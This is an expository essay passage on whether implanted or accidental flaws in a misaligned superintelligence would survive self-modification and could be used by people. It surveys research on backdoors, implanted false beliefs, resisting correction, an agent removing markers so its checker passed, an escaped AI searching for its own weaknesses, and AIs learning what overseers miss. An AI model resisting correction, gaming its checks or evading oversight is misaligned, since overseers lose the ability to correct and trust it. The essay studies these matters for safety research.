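Betley, Bao and colleagues came closer to testing for awareness of a flaw in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour. The models could then describe it, and one trained on insecure code reported that its code was insecure. That model presumably already knew what secure code looked like, so it had a sound standard to judge itself by, which a model with a wrong idea of security would lack. Models could also sometimes tell whether they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't state what triggered it. These backdoors came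 from ordinary training and had no cryptographic protection.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers tested whether models could notice changes to their own internal activity. They found patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, such as text in capital letters, and added them to a model's internal activity. They had told the model that this might happen, and asked whether it noticed anything. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time. It did so immediately, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. It may have invented some details in its reports, such as its remark that the thought felt "overly intense".

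*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, in which researchers tell the model that they will inject a thought on 50% of trials. A real flaw would come with no such announcement. Even with one, a failure to notice anything is weak evidence. If a model detects a fifth of injected thoughts and never raises a false alarm, then after it reports nothing, the chance that there was an injected thought is

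(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

That is barely below the initial 50%, so a model with this much insight would learn very little from examining itself and finding no flaws.

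## Whether flaws would survive self-modification

An AI could find a flaw in itself and choose to keep it. It could also lose a flaw it never noticed, by building a successor that happened not to have it. How long a weakness lasts therefore depends on whether the AI can see it, what the AI wants to change about itself, and who makes the changes.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems will want to be rational, and that trying to stop them from improving themselves probably won't work. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains why with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Most actions help a system once, but a change to its own code can help for the rest of its existence. If the robot finds a way to learn faster, it will play every later game better. A change that accidentally altered its goals would do equally lasting harm, so the robot has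 reason to study its design closely and make its goals explicit before changing its code.

The robot would also look for irrational preferences. Omohundro's example is an agent that drives in circles between Memphis, Chicago and New York, much like the taxi passenger. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on faults that somebody is currently exploiting. An AI that examines its own structure can also consider faults that nobody has exploited yet, and remove all of them if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro's later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), treats any irrationality as an opportunity for self-improvement.

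One of the better objections to Yudkowsky's view is that training barely selects against a flaw that causes one failure in 10,000 attempts, so such a flaw could survive training. But an AI that inspects itself could find the flaw before it causes a failure, which answers the objection.

The condition about cost matters, though. Let *q* be the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw, *L* the loss if they do, and *c* the cost of finding and fixing it. The repair is worthwhile if

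*q* × *L* > *c*

A flaw with a 1% chance (*q*) of causing a $1 million loss (*L*) is worth up to $10,000 to fix. An AI that expected people to search for its weaknesses would use a higher *q*, and if losing meant being switched off, *L* would be very large. A misaligned AI in conflict with people would therefore have more reason than most AIs to look for its own flaws, though it would have to guess *q* and *L* for those it hadn't found.

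Omohundro doesn't expect barriers to stop an AI from modifying itself. If engineers lock it out of its own code, it will treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they make it feel revulsion at changing itself, it might build a separate program to do what it can't, or run a new layer of software on top of itself and edit that. This seems right if the revulsion gets in the way of what the AI wants. An AI that really preferred to stay as it was wouldn't look for a way around that preference, although a preference only about its original code might leave it free to build something else.

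He also expects an AI to protect its goals from change, with a few odd exceptions. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might benefit from giving itself a desire for revenge, because others may leave it alone if they can see that it would retaliate even when doing so harms it. Anyone who provoked the agent and watched it waste resources on retaliation might mistake this deliberately installed trait for a weakness.

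### Reasons to leave a flaw alone

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, separate the claim that an AI could develop as Omohundro describes from the claim that it very likely would. They accept that it could, since each change would make it better at achieving its goal. They are less sure that it would, partly because people are intelligent agents too, and many of them don't try to become more rational. The Puritan John Cotton even warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. (A commenter objects that giving up some rationality for pleasure proves nothing. People who spend their savings on a trip to Tahiti haven't shown that they never wanted money.)

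An agent can also be exploitable in theory without losing much in practice. People fall for extended warranties, but they don't usually lose money to blatant tricks repeatedly. A perfect maximiser of expected utility would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't one yet has no reason to share that attitude. Bales finds it unclear whether AIs would modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

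Becoming a maximiser might be dangerous for the agent. If it left something it cared about out of its utility function, its future self would sacrifice that thing for the smallest gain in what the function did include. A person who forgot to list sleep among the things they value, for example, could lose all of it this way. An agent that understands itself poorly might reasonably decide not to take the risk.

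These objections are strong against the idea that an AI would turn itself into a perfect maximiser in one go, but weaker against the idea that it would make small repairs. For example, someone who couldn't list all their values can still stop buying extended warranties. So it makes sense to ask which flaws an AI would want to fix.

### Flaws an agent would pay to remove

Some flaws leave the agent worse off by its own standards, and it can see this in advance. For example, Casper's evidential reasoner rewrites itself before it faces the smoking lesion problem.

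Some invented numbers show how this works. Say that smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer costs it 100. Half of smokers have the gene that causes both, and so do 10% of non-smokers. When the moment comes, an evidential reasoner calculates

smoke: 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49

abstain: −0.1 × 100 = −10

and abstains. But suppose that a week earlier it can rewrite itself to reason causally, in which case it will smoke. If the decision to rewrite itself reveals nothing about the gene, its chance of having the gene is the same either way, say 20%. Then the options are

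rewrite: 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19

stay the same: −0.2 × 100 = −20

and it rewrites itself. The repair depends on that "if". Should people with the gene also be more likely to rewrite themselves so that they can smoke, rewriting would be bad news too, and the agent would stay as it was.

Casper notes that a causal reasoner that would have rewritten itself before facing Newcomb's problem still takes both boxes once they are in front of it, and later regrets its way of reasoning. A causal reasoner sees a benefit in rewriting itself only if it can do so early enough to affect what the predictor does. Suppose the predictor copies the agent's code on Monday and bases its prediction on that copy. A rewrite on Sunday could cause the predictor to put $1 million in the box, but a rewrite on Tuesday can't. A causal reasoner that first considers the matter on Tuesday will therefore build a successor that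 takes one box from predictors who examine it from then on, but both boxes from the predictor with Monday's copy.

In the game described above, a causal reasoner buys a box that is probably empty. If it would pay 20 cents on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale, it should be even more willing to rewrite itself for free so that it refuses the boxes. Self-modification would therefore remove the version of this weakness that loses real money, as long as the agent thinks about the sale beforehand.

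Casper concludes that most Achilles heels are not stable by default once a system builds successors or other helpers. He argues that an AI might not pass on a weakness even if it doesn't know the weakness exists. If engineers implanted it with a special training procedure, the AI probably won't repeat that procedure when it trains something new.

This is a large concession, since stability is one of the four properties that define an Achilles heel. He allows that some methods of making an AI accept shutdown may be exceptions, as may the belief that it lives in a simulation. Acceptance of shutdown might last because one standard requirement is that the AI doesn't use other agents to influence whether somebody presses the switch, which would rule out building a successor to guard the switch. The belief in a simulation might last because an AI that thinks simulators are watching has little reason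 to build a successor that doubts it, since the successor's behaviour might get them both switched off.

The other Achilles heels look safest in a system that can't build successors, such as a misaligned AI that is bad at designing AI.

### Circular preferences an agent might keep

A flaw in what the agent wants is different, because repairing it can mean acting against some of those wants. Bales gives the example of an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will give up resources to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so it will regard this as giving up resources for a worse outcome.

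The taxi passenger has the same problem. Suppose it builds a successor to run its affairs, and the successor ranks San Jose first, San Francisco second and Berkeley last. If the successor is in Berkeley, it will pay $50 for a taxi to San Jose. The passenger, which prefers Berkeley to San Jose, would rather have stayed and kept the $50.

Bales notes that this works only if the AI cares about outcomes regardless of which agent they happen to. A passenger that cared only about its own location wouldn't mind where its successor went.

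Even for an AI that does mind, the successor can be the better choice. The successor pays $50 once and stops, whereas the passenger loses $150 on every lap. So the passenger has good reason to keep its circular preferences while no taxis are around, but to fix them once drivers start to exploit them. An opponent who found such a weakness might do best to wait and use it to inflict one large loss, because repeated small losses would give the AI a reason to fix it.

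The passenger could also keep all three preferences and add a rule against paying to return to a city it has already paid to leave. If it started in Berkeley, it would ride to San Francisco and then to San Jose, and refuse the third taxi. It would lose $100 instead of an unlimited amount, without having to decide which preference to give up.

A strange preference isn't necessarily a weakness, and an agent that has one may see nothing to fix. Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays, for example, would turn down a treatment that made him mind it, because he would then spend money avoiding something he now considers harmless.

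### Faults in the standard itself

An AI has to judge a proposed change to itself by some standard, and that standard may be the flaw. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem mathematically. In its model, each action has two parts: one affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change to itself at any time. The paper compares three agents that differ in how they evaluate the future.

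| Agent | Utility function it judges the future by | Whose choices it expects in the future | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either its present or its future policy's | It gives itself a trivial goal and cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy's, whatever it changes | It damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its future policy's | It resists correction |

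Their example is an intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose it wins half its games, and each game counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that an endless series of perfect scores is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. (The win rates here are made up.) A hedonistic agent compares

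keep playing: 0.5 × 10 = 5

type the command: 1 × 10 = 10

and types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that a change like this is always among a hedonistic agent's best options. A realistic agent scores the same future by its present utility function. If an agent that no longer cares about its moves would win only 5% of games, the command is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the realistic agent leaves its code alone.

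The hedonistic agent's flaw would persist, because after the change every situation looks perfect to the agent and it never sees a reason to change back. The change is terrible by the standard of its original goal, and somebody who knew about the flaw could trigger it by pointing out the command to the agent. They might regret doing so, because in the worst case the agent would want only to survive and keep enjoying its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. In milder cases it wouldn't care whether anyone shut it down.

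An ignorant agent doesn't realise that changing itself will change what it does later. It assigns the same value to a harmless edit and a ruinous one, so it may make either. AIXI's anvil problem is similar, since both agents leave themselves out of their models of the world.

The realistic agent does best. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function and beliefs. Omohundro expects an AI to protect its goals in roughly this way. But the theorem holds whether or not the original utility function and beliefs are any good. If the designers specified the wrong goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins.

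Beliefs can cause the same problem. Exploration usually looks like a loss to an agent that already thinks it knows the best action, so a realistic agent might modify itself to never explore. Suppose the designers of the slot machine player that was afraid of the blue machine had made it try blue now and then. It would judge each try a mistake and delete the habit. By its own calculation this would be an improvement, but it would have removed the only part of its design that could have corrected it.

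Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose goals are meant to change as it learns may similarly prefer to stop learning, because its present utility function gives it no reason to want a different one later.

These results concern ideal agents that know exactly what each change will do. A real AI would often be wrong about that, and it might check its beliefs against other systems or outside evidence before editing them. Still, the results suggest that an opponent should expect mistakes in the standard an AI judges itself by to outlast its bad habits. The AI has a motive to fix a habit that scores badly by that standard, but it will tend to pass a mistake in the standard on to its next version.

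### Blocks on what an AI can think about

Some engineers might want to give an AI an epistemic exclusion, which prevents it from modelling some part of reality. One purpose would be to stop the AI from modelling people's minds in enough detail to manipulate them. Yudkowsky's *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) includes mathematical as well as physical facts, and allows for a milder version in which the AI may use only crude models of the forbidden part. If the exclusion is reflectively stable, the AI also doesn't want to model the forbidden part, so it has no reason to remove the limit.

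Yudkowsky asks how you would build an AI that was excellent at predicting everything except what was in your basement. But your electricity bill depends on whether there is a freezer in the basement, and the smell in the hall may depend on what is stored there. An AI that tried to predict the bill and the smell as well as possible might develop something that did the same job as a model of the basement, even if it wasn't technically one.

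Mathematics has the same difficulty. Suppose you want a brilliant mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. It mustn't add up the digits, since 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 shows that 333 is divisible by 9. It also mustn't notice what happens when somebody asks it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). Forbidding one route to the answer leaves many others open, and forbidding all of them would ruin the mathematician. (The flat-Earth argument relies on the same kind of connection between facts.)

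He adds that a partial exclusion may be good enough in practice. Engineers who don't want an AI to manipulate them may not need it to be completely ignorant of minds, and may accept worse predictions about other things. As of 2015, he knew of nobody who had investigated how to build an exclusion that would last.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that an AI would remove a block on its thinking even if it shared its makers' aims. In its scenario, engineers stop an AI from thinking about distant alien superintelligences, because just working out what such beings would want from it might sway the AI. After reading a science fiction story about a mysterious hacker who may not be human, the AI starts to wonder whether its makers are who they seem to be. It then notices that something odd happens whenever it tries to think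 about alien superintelligences. Its makers probably installed the block for good reasons, but the aliens could have installed it instead, and the AI can rule this out only by removing the block. It does so out of duty to its makers.

The essay presents this as only one scenario, and a rather strange one. But the worry would arise even without aliens, because anyone who discovers that they can't think about a particular subject has reason to ask who benefits. A misaligned AI would be more suspicious than the well-meaning AI in the story, since it would already know that its makers' interests differed from its own.

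A block on thinking about a subject would last longer if the AI agreed with it, because the AI would have less reason to remove it. Jurors who accept the rule against reading about their trial, for example, don't look for ways around it. Getting a misaligned AI to agree this sincerely would already be some progress on alignment, but engineers might manage it for one narrow subject before they could do it for everything.

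### Improvement by a research process

All of this assumes that the AI decides what to change. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that improvement needs to work that way. AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as developing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires an agent that can do everything. He concludes that self-transforming agents are a possible product of this process but have no natural role in it.

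An animal has to learn with the same brain it acts with, but software developers can separate learning from acting. Each released version of an AI system can be fixed, while developers gather data from many copies, build an upgrade in one place, test it and send it out. Drexler's comparison lists self-modification as necessary for evolved systems and optional for engineered ones.

If he is right, the AI's motives matter much less. Developers can fix a circular preference that the AI would have liked to keep, or leave in place a flaw that it would have wanted to remove, either because they haven't noticed the flaw or because they find it useful. Casper's point about special training procedures then has the opposite implication, since developers who want an Achilles heel in every version can repeat the procedure that implants it.

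Under central development, every copy of a release has the same flaws, but a failure discovered in one copy can lead to a repair in all of them. Drexler writes that such a process would use teams that attack and defend the system, among other services, so it could search for hostile inputs instead of waiting for someone to use one.

This describes fairly well how companies work in late 2026. Models do a growing share of the research, but people still decide which new models to train and release. It is less reassuring about a misaligned AI that has escaped its developers. Drexler argues that putting all the research ability inside one agent makes development harder without compensating advantage. That may be true for a company, but an agent that people want to shut down gains a great deal by not depending on them. The distinction could also fade within a company if copies of a single model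 did nearly all the research and reviewed each other's work.

### False beliefs that withstand argument

Experiments with language models give some idea of how well implanted flaws last, although none of the models could redesign itself. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe 24 false claims. Their best method had another model write about 40,000 documents that treated a claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained the target model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

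The models used the claims in new situations. One that believed the cake claim would put 450°F into code for a smart oven. Telling the models that their training had included something false, and that they should answer from first principles, only slightly weakened the beliefs. In another test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions, but the trained models mostly kept their beliefs and often tried to persuade the second model. Giving a model the false claim only in its instructions worked much less well, because the model often gave up the claim under pressure.

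No method of making the model think longer consistently reduced the false beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and varied how much it thought before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In one case the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice, considered it, and still chose 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training doesn't reward models for questioning what they firmly believe.

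Beliefs added by training were much more fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the cube when it solved physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a text that made this claim, it could identify the claim as false.

Slocum and colleagues also trained simple detectors to tell true statements from false ones using a smaller model's internal activity. The detectors caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. An AI that examined itself with such a detector would therefore find its absurd beliefs more easily than its plausible ones.

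Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a more efficient method than training a model on each claim separately. They trained a single small model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its instructions. On simple questions involving claims it had not seen in training, the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. A separate measurement of the model's internal activity found little sign that it represented the tagged claims as false. However, it abandoned these beliefs more easily when challenged than models trained on one claim at a time did.

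A model trained to change its beliefs in response to a tag in its instructions has something close to an Achilles heel, because whoever writes the tag can change what it believes. This training didn't lower the model's scores on three tests of general ability. However, an AI that controlled its own instructions could presumably keep other people's tags out.

Neither experiment gave the models a way to test the claims. A superintelligence that doubted the cake temperature could bake cakes at different temperatures and compare them. Four turns of argument and 1,200 tokens of thought are also far less than a superintelligence could use, so these results can't show that a false belief would survive its scrutiny. But they are evidence against the idea that reasoning alone reliably removes false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues also found some evidence that implanting beliefs works better in larger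 models and still works when models know about the technique.

A false belief of this kind could also pass to a successor. If an AI believed the cake claim and wrote its successor's training documents, it would present the claim as true in them, unintentionally repeating the researchers' method.

### Missing knowledge and hidden traits

Omitting material from the training data creates a different kind of gap. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of similar text, which was more than ten times the resistance earlier methods achieved by altering a finished model.

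But the models could still use the information when somebody gave it to them, for example through a search tool. An AI with such a gap doesn't need to repair itself if it can look up what it doesn't know. The gap would last only while people kept the material from it, and even then a superintelligence might work out the missing facts from related ones, as Yudkowsky's mathematician could with 333.

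Traits can also spread through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained another copy of the original model on them. That copy named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models (the versions that exist before such training).

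If an AI trains a replacement on its own answers to get rid of a flaw, the replacement may still pick up the flaw if it starts from the same base model. This can happen even when the answers look harmless, and reading through them won't reveal the problem. An unrelated base model would be safer in this respect because traits wouldn't transfer as easily, but this would also make it harder for the AI to pass on its goals, which it may want the replacement to inherit.

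Casper expects weaknesses to disappear when an AI doesn't repeat the training that implanted them. The owl experiment is a reason for caution, because the second model became fond of owls without going through the training that made the first one fond of them.

### A program that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to an AI that rewrites itself. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that changes its own code only after proving the change is beneficial. Such proofs are rarely available for real software, and they face the Löbian obstacle, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. The program is a coding agent that proposes a change to its own code and tests the new version on programming tasks. It archives working versions, and later changes can start from any of them, including ones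 that did less well.

The agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark that covers several programming languages. But the agent edited only the code around a language model, such as the tools for viewing and changing files. The model stayed the same, so any blind spot in it would have carried over to every version unless the new code happened to compensate for it.

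The researchers also asked the system to fix the agent's tendency to sometimes claim it had used a tool, such as one for running tests, when it hadn't. They measured this with markers in the agent's records that showed whether it had used the tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the checker no longer had anything to detect.

The archive kept a record of every change, so human programmers could see what had happened. An AI modifying itself could also keep such a record and put the checker where the program being tested can't alter it. It would have to do this before the first bad change, because a version that had already learned to prefer the perfect score would have no reason to look at the record.

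## Whether people could find and use a weakness in time

Even if a misaligned superintelligence had a flaw that outlasted self-modification, the flaw would be useless to people who didn't know about it or couldn't reach it. To use it, they would have to:

- find it before the AI did
- get the AI into the situation where it matters
- gain something lasting before the AI repaired itself.

The gain has to last because an AI that recovers from a loss will probably be more careful afterwards. A driver who takes $150 from the taxi passenger is $150 richer, but the passenger may fix its preferences that night and still have a fortune. A trick that gave the driver permanent control of the fortune would have to work only once, even if the passenger understood it a minute later.

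### Who finds the flaw first

Developers can search for weaknesses before they release an AI, because they have its weights and can test as many copies as they can afford, wiping each copy's memory after every attempt. Researchers found the ring trap in KataGo in much this way, by practising against a frozen copy.

The head start shrinks if the AI escapes with its own weights. It can then run the same searches on itself and read everything people have published about flaws in AI, including Casper's paper. People could keep their best discoveries secret, but then few outside experts could check that the flaws were real. And if the AI has retrained itself since people last copied it, a trick that fooled every copy may fail on the original.

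Some invented numbers show how quickly an opportunity could disappear. Say that the AI has a 50% chance each month of finding any particular flaw that remains, and that people need three months to prepare. A flaw they already know about will still be there with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. If they know about five unrelated flaws, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.875⁵ ≈ 49%

So people would do much better with several weaknesses than with one, provided the weaknesses were unrelated. A single repair might remove all those that shared a cause.

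Repairing a weakness may also take little computing power. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computing power it took to train language models until a standard automated attack succeeded no more than 10% of the time. The amount grew roughly as *N*^0.6, where *N* is model size, so a model ten times as large needed only about four times as much. For the smallest model, this was about 0.3% of the computing power used in its original training, and for the largest, 0.03%.

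But those models were preparing for a kind of attack their trainers already knew about. In similar experiments, Howe and colleagues found that the defender needed more resources relative to the attacker when the attack was new. People would therefore have the best chance with a weakness the AI hadn't thought to look for. They might get only one attempt, because a failure would show the AI where they thought it was weak.

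### Getting the AI to take a bad bet

Many of the Achilles heels Casper describes make an agent accept bad bets. This could help people if the AI staked something that mattered, such as its computing power, but Casper has two objections to relying on such bets.

One problem is that a powerful agent doesn't have to follow the rules. Newcomb's problem is a dilemma only for an agent that can't steal the $1 million. Similarly, an AI that lost its data centre in a bet might refuse to hand it over. Designers could try to give the AI a desire to follow the rules of such games. Casper thinks this would be simpler than giving it goals that are generally compatible with people's, but still a significant problem. If designers could give a misaligned AI one desire that reliably constrained it, a desire not to hurt anyone might be more useful.

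His other objection is that an honest reward could often produce the same behaviour, since an agent that falls for one of these bets does so because it expects to gain. Suppose people want an AI to give up some computing power. They could promise it an endlessly growing reward that it will never collect, as in the procrastination paradox, or they could offer a reward that they will actually deliver. The AI has to believe the offer in either case, but the honest reward doesn't depend on a flaw that may vanish once the AI notices it.

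This objection is strongest when people have something the AI wants and can't easily take. If people had little to offer, a trick might still be worth trying, because they would give up less than in an honest deal. However, an AI that could take what it wanted would have little reason to accept either an honest offer or a deceptive one.

### Philosophical landmines

Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist, was the reader who suggested to Casper that "philosophical landmines" could stop a hostile AI. One of his examples is Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two identical piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Another is the question of whether the AI is real or merely possible. In proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021), he says such problems "may halt the AI forever".

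In the comments on *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Turchin advised against publishing the best landmines because they could be people's last defence, but put the chance that it would work at about 0.1%. Casper replied that using Achilles heels to contain an AI was an interesting idea and might work for some of them, but that others would be cumbersome to use and a bribe would be simpler.

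Even 0.1% may be too high. People choosing between two identical tins of soup just take one, and an AI could do the same. A time limit could also stop a program from working on a problem it hasn't solved. An AI that does many things at once could leave one process working on the donkey problem and carry on with the rest.

Turchin saw a benefit if landmines failed, because an AI that none of them could stop would be very stable and so more likely to stay aligned. But this helps only if the AI is aligned to begin with, since the same stability would make a misaligned AI more likely to keep its bad goals.

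### An AI that suspects it lives in a simulation

Another hope is that an AI will behave well because it thinks its world might be a simulation. Casper notes that if it believes the simulators could switch it off for misbehaving, the effect is like an off switch that it can't stop anyone from pressing.

The AI might not need to think this very likely. *Alignment by default* starts from Yudkowsky's example of a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with machinery to collect its energy. To leave a hole so that sunlight still reached Earth, it would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that energy, or less than one part in two billion. The essay suggests that the AI would surely see a greater chance than that that somebody was testing whether it would spare its creators. The comparison is fair if the AI would lose about as much by failing the test as it could gain from the real Sun. If the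 simulators have less to offer, the AI has to think a test correspondingly more likely.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that people actually run such tests. If a human civilisation ever succeeds in aligning a superintelligence, it could simulate many societies that are about to build AI. The simulators would watch any misaligned AI that took over one of these worlds. If it promptly changed its own code so that it would never harm the people on Earth, they would give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, it could expect at most a server to run on.

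An AI that took over the real world might know about this plan (Matolcsi wrote the essay partly for it to read) and be unable to tell which world it was in. Let *p* be its probability that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing people gains it ten planets if it is, and costs it one planet if it isn't. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it should spare them when

10 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

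so *p* must be above 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi admits that the AI could lose much more than a planet by keeping Earth habitable, because doing so might delay its expansion into space, and some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. The simulators would have to offer more to make up for this, and he thinks they would have the resources to do so.

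How much they could ask for depends on whether the AI's goal has a limit. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that it lives in a simulation. If it gives up power there, it gets ten planets. If it keeps power and the world turns out to be real, it gets 10²⁰. It gets nothing if it guesses wrong. An AI that values every planet equally compares

give up power: 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 planets

keep power: 0.01 × 10²⁰ = 10¹⁸ planets

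and keeps power, even though it is almost certain that somebody is watching. An AI that needs only one planet to do everything it wants compares a 99% chance of success with a 1% chance, and gives up power. Casper makes the same point about goals that an AI can almost completely satisfy. Matolcsi would accordingly ask more of an AI that cared only about its own survival. He would want it to hand the world to a successor aligned with people, in return for a guarantee that it could live on.

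In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI could tell it was in the real world. They say the real world contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, and far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. The AI could also make a superhumanly clever stock trade and watch a billion human trades follow over the next day, which its makers would find very hard to fake.

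This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to fool an AI with present technology, and Matolcsi agrees that people can't do that. It is less decisive against simulators with the resources of a galaxy. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that the AI would have no reason to think such beings cared how it treated people. For all it knew, some alien might be upset if it *didn't* kill them. If the AI thought simulators who wanted people spared were as likely and as generous as those who wanted them killed, the two incentives would cancel out, and it would be left with the definite value of Earth's resources. Matolcsi doesn't expect them to cancel, because the descendants of people have an obvious reason to simulate this moment in history and most other beings don't.

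Matolcsi also discusses Soares's objection that people may have almost no chance of aligning a superintelligence. If success took 75 lucky coin tosses, the odds would be about one in 4 × 10²², and the few survivors could hardly offer enough in trade to secure a single star for everyone else. Matolcsi replies that the AI should consider how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, which may be much more often than ours would from its present position.

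Neither side has evidence about what simulators want, so it is hard to say how an AI would settle the question. Matolcsi doesn't treat the plan as a reliable defence. An AI might dismiss the idea, or accept it and still kill a great many people in its hurry to take over.

If he is right about the odds, though, an AI that spares people isn't making a mistake and has no flaw to repair. If he is wrong, the belief may not last. Casper expects an AI to grow less confident in it as time passes without a sign of the simulators. This is one reason for Matolcsi's condition that the AI change its code early, before it learns enough to test whether the world is real.

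### A forecast from 2023

In March 2023, FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems robust to hostile inputs before transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). It gave a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. FAR.AI therefore thought it 80% likely that the first transformative systems would still be vulnerable.

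The forecast counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. An AI could meet this low bar even if a fraudster could always trick it into giving up 10% more in a trade, so a "robust" superintelligence might still have plenty of minor weaknesses.

FAR.AI expected a late solution mainly because the world would spend far more on the problem once much of the economy depended on AI, and AI could do some of the research. It compared this to encryption, where people kept breaking each other's ciphers for decades. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, was still secure in practice when FAR.AI wrote. The case for never finding a solution was that progress in machine learning tends to help attackers as well as defenders. Intelligence also hasn't made humans immune to manipulation, for example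 by cults.

FAR.AI doesn't seem to have published new percentages since. In November 2025, its chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that testers could still get past all the safeguards on leading models within a week. He has since become more hopeful. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he is fairly optimistic that careful developers can contain the worst misuse, although some companies' models remain easy to attack.

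He is optimistic partly because of better ways to monitor a model's reasoning and internal activity. Monitoring can catch a model's mistakes without making them less likely, so this progress doesn't show that models' blind spots are disappearing. A misaligned superintelligence could presumably set up monitors for itself, though they might share its blind spots.

### Weaknesses that AIs share

The AIs that people rely on would probably have lasting weaknesses similar to a misaligned AI's if developers built them in similar ways. Even an AI with excellent intentions could do great harm if somebody tricked it. FAR.AI expects governments and other well-resourced groups to try this, perhaps with AIs of their own, and a misaligned AI could try too.

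FAR.AI worries most about overseers, the AI systems that developers use to train and check other AIs. When an overseer scores an AI's answers, those that fool it earn high scores, and training makes them more common. The AI doesn't have to intend this or even be very capable. The adversaries that beat KataGo, for example, needed only a fraction of its training. A misaligned AI could therefore look well behaved after training because it had learned what its overseer misses.

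Hiding the overseer's design would help only a little, since people have often fooled systems they knew almost nothing about. If the overseer were a copy of the AI it was checking, the AI could test its attacks on itself.

Many flaws would do no serious damage. FAR.AI imagines a self-driving car that keeps circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. That would annoy the passengers, but if the car still avoided crashes above all else, nobody would die. A flaw in an overseer is more dangerous because it can affect the goals of every system the overseer helps train.

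If researchers never solve the problem, fear of retaliation may be the main thing stopping AIs from exploiting one another. FAR.AI considers this less stable than nuclear deterrence, because a cyberattack is usually much harder to trace than a missile launch. AIs might instead agree to change themselves so that they couldn't attack each other, if each could check that the others had done it. Or one AI might get so far ahead that it could defend itself against all the rest, which would leave people dependent on that system's goals.
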